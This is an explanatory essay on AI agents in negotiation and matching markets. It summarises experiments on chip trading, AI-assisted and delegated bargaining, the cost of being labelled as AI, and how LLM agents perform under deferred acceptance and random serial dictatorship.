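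Shared errors could help in one respect, by making worthwhile deals less likely to fail. Suppose a car is worth at least $18,000 to its seller and up to $22,000 to a buyer, but each agent estimates its own side's limit and is typically off by $2,000. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the buyer's estimated limit falls below the seller's in about 8% of negotiations, and the deal fails. If the errors have a correlation of 0.68, the failure rate drops to about 0.6%, because the two agents tend to be wrong in the same direction.

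The price would still be wrong. If both agents overestimate by $1,000, the midpoint moves from $20,000 to $21,000, which costs the buyer $1,000.

The benefit also disappears if a model errs in different directions depending on its role. Ross and colleagues describe this risk in medical billing but haven't tested it. Hospitals' agents might all claim too much while insurers' agents all reject too much, and the two sides would then disagree more often, even if every agent ran on the same model.

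The financial results depend on a public price that everyone's trades move. Private bargaining has no such price, so one bad deal needn't affect the next. But if agents look up the same price guide before they negotiate, an error in it could shift thousands of deals at once. As with the false market comments, using different models would give little protection if they all relied on the guide.

The freight and hiring results apply most directly before bargaining starts, when agents decide whom to approach. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies are poor at making different choices, and the agents in Microsoft's marketplace usually took the first proposal, so crowding is likely wherever sellers have limited capacity. Crowding could also change the bargaining. Hedden and Raghavan note that a shared ranking concentrates job offers on fewer candidates, who may use them to negotiate higher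 pay. In the same way, a plumber whom every homeowner's agent contacts first could charge more than an equally good one lower on the list. In the freight simulation, a formula raised the favoured carrier's price over almost two weeks, but a carrier with its own bargaining agent could ask for more as soon as the requests came in.

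## Group trading and matching under different market rules

Crowding and missed trades depend partly on a market's rules, such as who can make an offer, who can answer it and when a deal becomes final. These rules govern what agents can do once they meet, whereas the mediator that Madmon and Tennenholtz propose would influence which agents people choose in the first place.

### Trading chips in groups of three

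In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people, language models and a purpose-built program play the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. The value of each other colour differs by player and is drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players know only their own values.

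Players take turns proposing a trade, such as five blue chips for five green ones. They can't send messages. The other two players answer at the same time, and if both accept, the game picks one of them at random. Each player proposes three times, so a game has nine proposals.

Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. Each blue chip that moves from the first player to the second creates $0.70 of surplus. If the first player trades five blue chips for five green ones, the first player gains 5 × (0.50 − 0.20) = $1.50 and the second gains 5 × (0.90 − 0.50) = $2.00. If the first player gets eight green chips instead, the gains are $3.00 and $0.50. The total is $3.50 either way, but trading ten blue chips for ten green ones would double it to $7.00. The group's surplus therefore depends on which chips move and how many, while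 the exchange rate only determines how the players split it.

In the experiment, 216 people played 144 games in groups of three. The researchers then replayed the games with groups of AI agents, using the same chips and values. Each group contained only one kind of player. The table shows the share of the maximum surplus that each kind realised. The maximum is calculated as if everyone's values were known, so players who have to guess them would rarely reach it.

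| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between people and GPT-4o could be due to chance. Both language models date from May 2024, and newer ones have long since replaced them.

### Similar totals from different strategies

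People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. The next table covers the offers that other players accepted in the three-colour game.

| Proposer | Proposer's average gain | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian program | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o made generous offers, and other copies of it usually accepted them. People asked for more and had more offers rejected. The generous offers didn't lower the group's total, because whatever the proposer gave up went to the player who accepted.

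When all the players are copies of the same model, each also benefits from the others' generosity, since it makes three offers and answers six. A habit of conceding therefore does no visible harm in self-play. It could do harm against a tougher opponent, and Qian and colleagues warn that such models may compromise too much in adversarial negotiations. They didn't test mixed groups, so they couldn't measure that harm.

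The Bayesian program did best by asking for a lot, even though other players often rejected its offers. It starts with every possible set of values for the other players and rules some out after each answer. For example, if a player turns down six green chips for five of its blue ones, the program concludes that this player values a blue chip at $0.60 or more. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, given the chance that someone accepts.

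A rejected offer uses up one of the nine turns, but the program learns from it. This works well against copies of itself, which accept any trade that benefits them. If a person refused a slightly profitable trade in the hope of a better one, the program would wrongly conclude that the person had nothing to gain from it.

Qian and colleagues attribute people's offers to a sense of fairness, because many were close to one chip for one chip. The evidence for this is mixed. In a survey after the game, 112 answers described trying to maximise profit and only 56 described a collaborative strategy. A one-for-one swap also isn't equal in value unless the chips happen to be worth the same. People may have chosen it because it is simple, much as players who must all pick the same number choose an obvious one.

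Gemini 1.5 Pro's accepted offers in the two-colour game lost it an average of $0.31, despite instructions not to propose trades that lose money.

### An advisor, a coach or a delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, let people use AI in the same game. The 243 participants formed 81 groups of three, and each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

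- An advisor recommended a move and explained it, and the player could change it.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

On every turn, players decided privately whether to use the help. All three kinds of help ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Qian and colleagues' tests, about 90% of that model's offers had been one-for-one swaps. Groups made up entirely of agents with new instructions realised 0.595 of the maximum surplus, compared with 0.537 for groups of people without AI. This lead is modest, since each figure has a margin of 0.024, though the paper calls it superhuman.

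| Help available | Change in group surplus, as a share of the maximum | *p* after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 1.0 |
| Coach | +0.026 | 1.0 |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.10 |

Only the delegate made a noticeable difference. Its effect was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.03), but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help. In addition, the groups without AI came from Qian and colleagues' earlier experiment, so differences between the two sets of participants could explain part of the gain.

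The advisor and the coach used the same model, but people often overruled it. They changed the advisor's offer about 29% of the time, and they kept their own draft about 70% of the time after seeing the coach's feedback. Zhu and colleagues think people filtered out the model's best offers this way. Even so, 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor for another game, and only 19% would choose the delegate. Many of those who preferred the advisor liked keeping control.

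### Gains for people who didn't delegate

About half of the delegate's benefit went to players who never used it to make an offer. Players in groups without AI had earned an average of 0.179 of the maximum surplus each. In games with a delegate, its users earned 0.201 and non-users earned 0.218. About 65% of players were users, so the average gain per player breaks down as follows:

users: 0.65 × 0.022 = 0.014

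non-users: 0.35 × 0.039 = 0.014

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the larger trades that delegates proposed. In the example with blue and green chips, a cautious person might offer two blue chips for two green ones, which creates $1.40. A delegate might offer ten for ten, which creates $7.00. The player who accepts keeps $4.00 of that, whether or not they use AI. In the experiment, players gained more from accepting a delegate's offer than from accepting a person's, and they accepted both about equally often.

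The evidence for this spillover is suggestive at best. The non-users' gain was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.16), and players didn't clearly earn more when their opponents delegated more often. People also chose whether to delegate, so non-users may have been better players. But in the games with an advisor, people who didn't use it for offers earned 0.162, less than players in groups without AI, which counts against that explanation.

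If the spillover is real, people will delegate too little, for the same reason that users in the MIT competition had too little incentive to choose warm agents: each user's choice benefits others. A player could do best by letting the others delegate, but if all three players did that, nobody would propose the larger trades.

### Bargainers labelled as AI

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, players decided privately whether to delegate, which gave others little chance to treat AI offers differently. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested what happens when people think they are bargaining with AI. All 2,234 participants were human, but their opponents' screens labelled some of them as AI. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing.

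| In groups with both labels | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than players labelled as human. Being left out of deals accounted for 29% of the gap, and worse terms accounted for the other 71%. The worse terms began with the opening offers. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. A gap remained even in deals that all three players accepted.

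Telling people that the AI represented a human didn't clearly narrow the gap. It was £0.148 with that description and £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as acting independently, though the study couldn't rule out a modest difference. A person who sends an agent to bargain with people may therefore get worse terms even if the agent bargains as well as the person would.

Most of this loss went to other players. In groups where everyone had the same label, players averaged £0.805 if labelled human and £0.768 if labelled AI, a difference of only 5%. The estimated penalty for an AI label was also smaller against two opponents labelled AI (£0.100) than against two labelled human (£0.147). The first people to delegate to AI agents might therefore lose the most, and the penalty could shrink as agents become common. But people made all the decisions in this study, and Godazgar and colleagues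 didn't test whether AI agents would also offer less to other AI agents.

### Two procedures for choosing partners

Rules can also determine who deals with whom. In June 2026, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino tested this in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* with five agents on each side of a market without prices, such as five job seekers and five companies with one job each. Every agent had a ranking of the agents on the other side.

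A set of matches is stable if no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Unstable matches tend to break down because such a pair has a reason to leave their partners for each other. Considering only the job seekers' preferences, Hoshino and colleagues call a set of matches efficient if no other set would make one job seeker better off without making another worse off.

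An invented market with three job seekers and three companies shows how the two goals can conflict.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Y | X | Z |
| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Cara | X | Y | Z |
| Company X | Ann | Cara | Ben |
| Company Y | Ben | Ann | Cara |
| Company Z | Ann | Ben | Cara |

In deferred acceptance, job seekers apply in order of preference, and each company provisionally keeps the best applicant it has had so far:

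1. Ann applies to Y, while Ben and Cara apply to X. X keeps Cara and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Y, which prefers Ben and rejects Ann.
3. Ann applies to X, which prefers Ann and rejects Cara.
4. Cara applies to Y, which keeps Ben, and then to Z, which has no other applicant.

Ann ends up at X, Ben at Y and Cara at Z. This matching is stable, because every company a job seeker would have preferred hired someone it likes better. But it isn't efficient, because Ann and Ben would both get their first choice if they swapped jobs.

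In random serial dictatorship, a lottery sets the order and each job seeker takes their favourite remaining job. If the order is Ann, Ben, Cara, then Ann takes Y, Ben takes X and Cara gets Z. The matching is efficient but not stable, because Cara would rather work at X than at Z, and X would rather have Cara than Ben.

Job seekers can't gain by misstating their preferences under either procedure. In deferred acceptance, a rejection doesn't hurt their chances at the next company, because companies can still replace someone they have accepted. The Boston mechanism, once common in school admissions, lacks this protection because every acceptance is final. In the example, Y would accept Ann and X would accept Cara in the first step, leaving Ben with Z. Ben could have got Y by pretending to like it best.

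### Free negotiation against fixed procedures

Hoshino and colleagues compared these procedures with free negotiation, in which agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. In one version, who talked to whom was random in each round. In the other, job seekers chose which company to approach. They tested GPT-5.2 without reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five sets of preferences and three descriptions of the market, and ran each combination 100 times.

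| Market | Runs with a stable result | Runs with an efficient result |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation with random partners | At most 60% | At most 46% |
| Negotiation with chosen partners | Mostly below 70% | Mostly below 70% |
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% | Depends on the preferences |
| Random serial dictatorship | Depends on the preferences | At least 99% |

The ranges cover both models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Deferred acceptance did worst with GPT-5.2 when the prompt described a job market, with about 86–95% of runs stable. Random serial dictatorship worked almost perfectly with both models. Free negotiation sometimes did very well when job seekers chose whom to approach, with 99% and 100% of Gemini's runs stable under two sets of preferences. GPT-5.2 reached 100% stability in one version of the school market, and 84–93% of its runs with that set of preferences were efficient.

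Part of the procedures' advantage may come from when deals became final. In free negotiation, an acceptance ended the search for both agents, as it does in the Boston mechanism, so a company that accepted early couldn't switch to a better applicant. A marketplace might get some of the benefit of deferred acceptance by making early deals provisional, though Hoshino and colleagues didn't test that.

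The agents were also more honest than people. In deferred acceptance, they submitted their true ranking 95% of the time for two of the preference sets, compared with about 55% for people in an earlier experiment with the same instructions. In random serial dictatorship, they did so 99–100% of the time. Some agents named the procedure or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. They had probably learned about these procedures in training, so they might not be as honest under an unfamiliar one.

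Results also varied with the complexity of the rules and the wording of the prompt. Top trading cycles is a more complicated procedure in which job seekers in effect trade the priority that companies give them. Honesty is also the best strategy there, but Gemini agents typically gave their true ranking only 70–90% of the time. Across all the markets, 60% of runs were efficient when the prompt described job seekers and companies, compared with 67% when it described schools or nurseries, even though the preferences were the same.

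### What rules can and can't repair

Good market rules can recover some missed trades. Under deferred acceptance, agents don't have to find the right partner by chance or worry about committing too early. Such rules can also remove the incentive for agents to misstate their preferences, at least on the side that applies. Companies that receive the applications may still gain by misstating theirs.

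The rules also affect who benefits. Among all the stable results, deferred acceptance gives applicants the one they like best and companies the one they like least. It would therefore favour shoppers if their agents applied to sellers, and sellers if their agents applied to shoppers.

Prices make the problem harder. If a platform asked every chip trader for their values and calculated the best trades, as Qian and colleagues did to find the maximum, traders could gain by misstating their values. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem limits what any procedure can achieve in that situation. Deferred acceptance avoids this because there is no price to push up or down. If the parties still had to agree on a price after being matched, their agents could bluff again.

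These markets were also tiny. Three chip traders had nine turns, and five job seekers can fill five jobs in only 120 ways. Every agent in the matching study knew everyone's preferences. On a platform with thousands of sellers, an agent would first have to find and rank them. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, consumers' gains often fell when agents saw more options.

No matching rule can correct an agent that has misunderstood its user. Hoshino and colleagues gave each agent its ranking, so their honesty rates measure only whether the agent passed that ranking on. A real agent has to work out the ranking from what its user says and may get it wrong, as the agent in Anthropic's office market did when it bought its user a second identical snowboard. Deferred acceptance would then produce a stable result for preferences the user doesn't have. Showing users the ranking before the agent submits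 it would catch some of these mistakes.

A bias that many agents share is harder to detect. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all use a model that overrates company X. Ann's agent now lists X first, although Ann would prefer Y. The other two lists stay the same because Ben and Cara already want X most. If the lottery again puts Ann first, Ben second and Cara third, then Ann gets X, Ben gets Y and Cara gets Z. Ann and Ben would both be happier if they swapped, and with accurate lists both would have got their first choice. But the result is efficient according to the submitted lists, which are identical, so any swap would seem to make someone worse off. A platform that has only the lists can't tell that anything went wrong.
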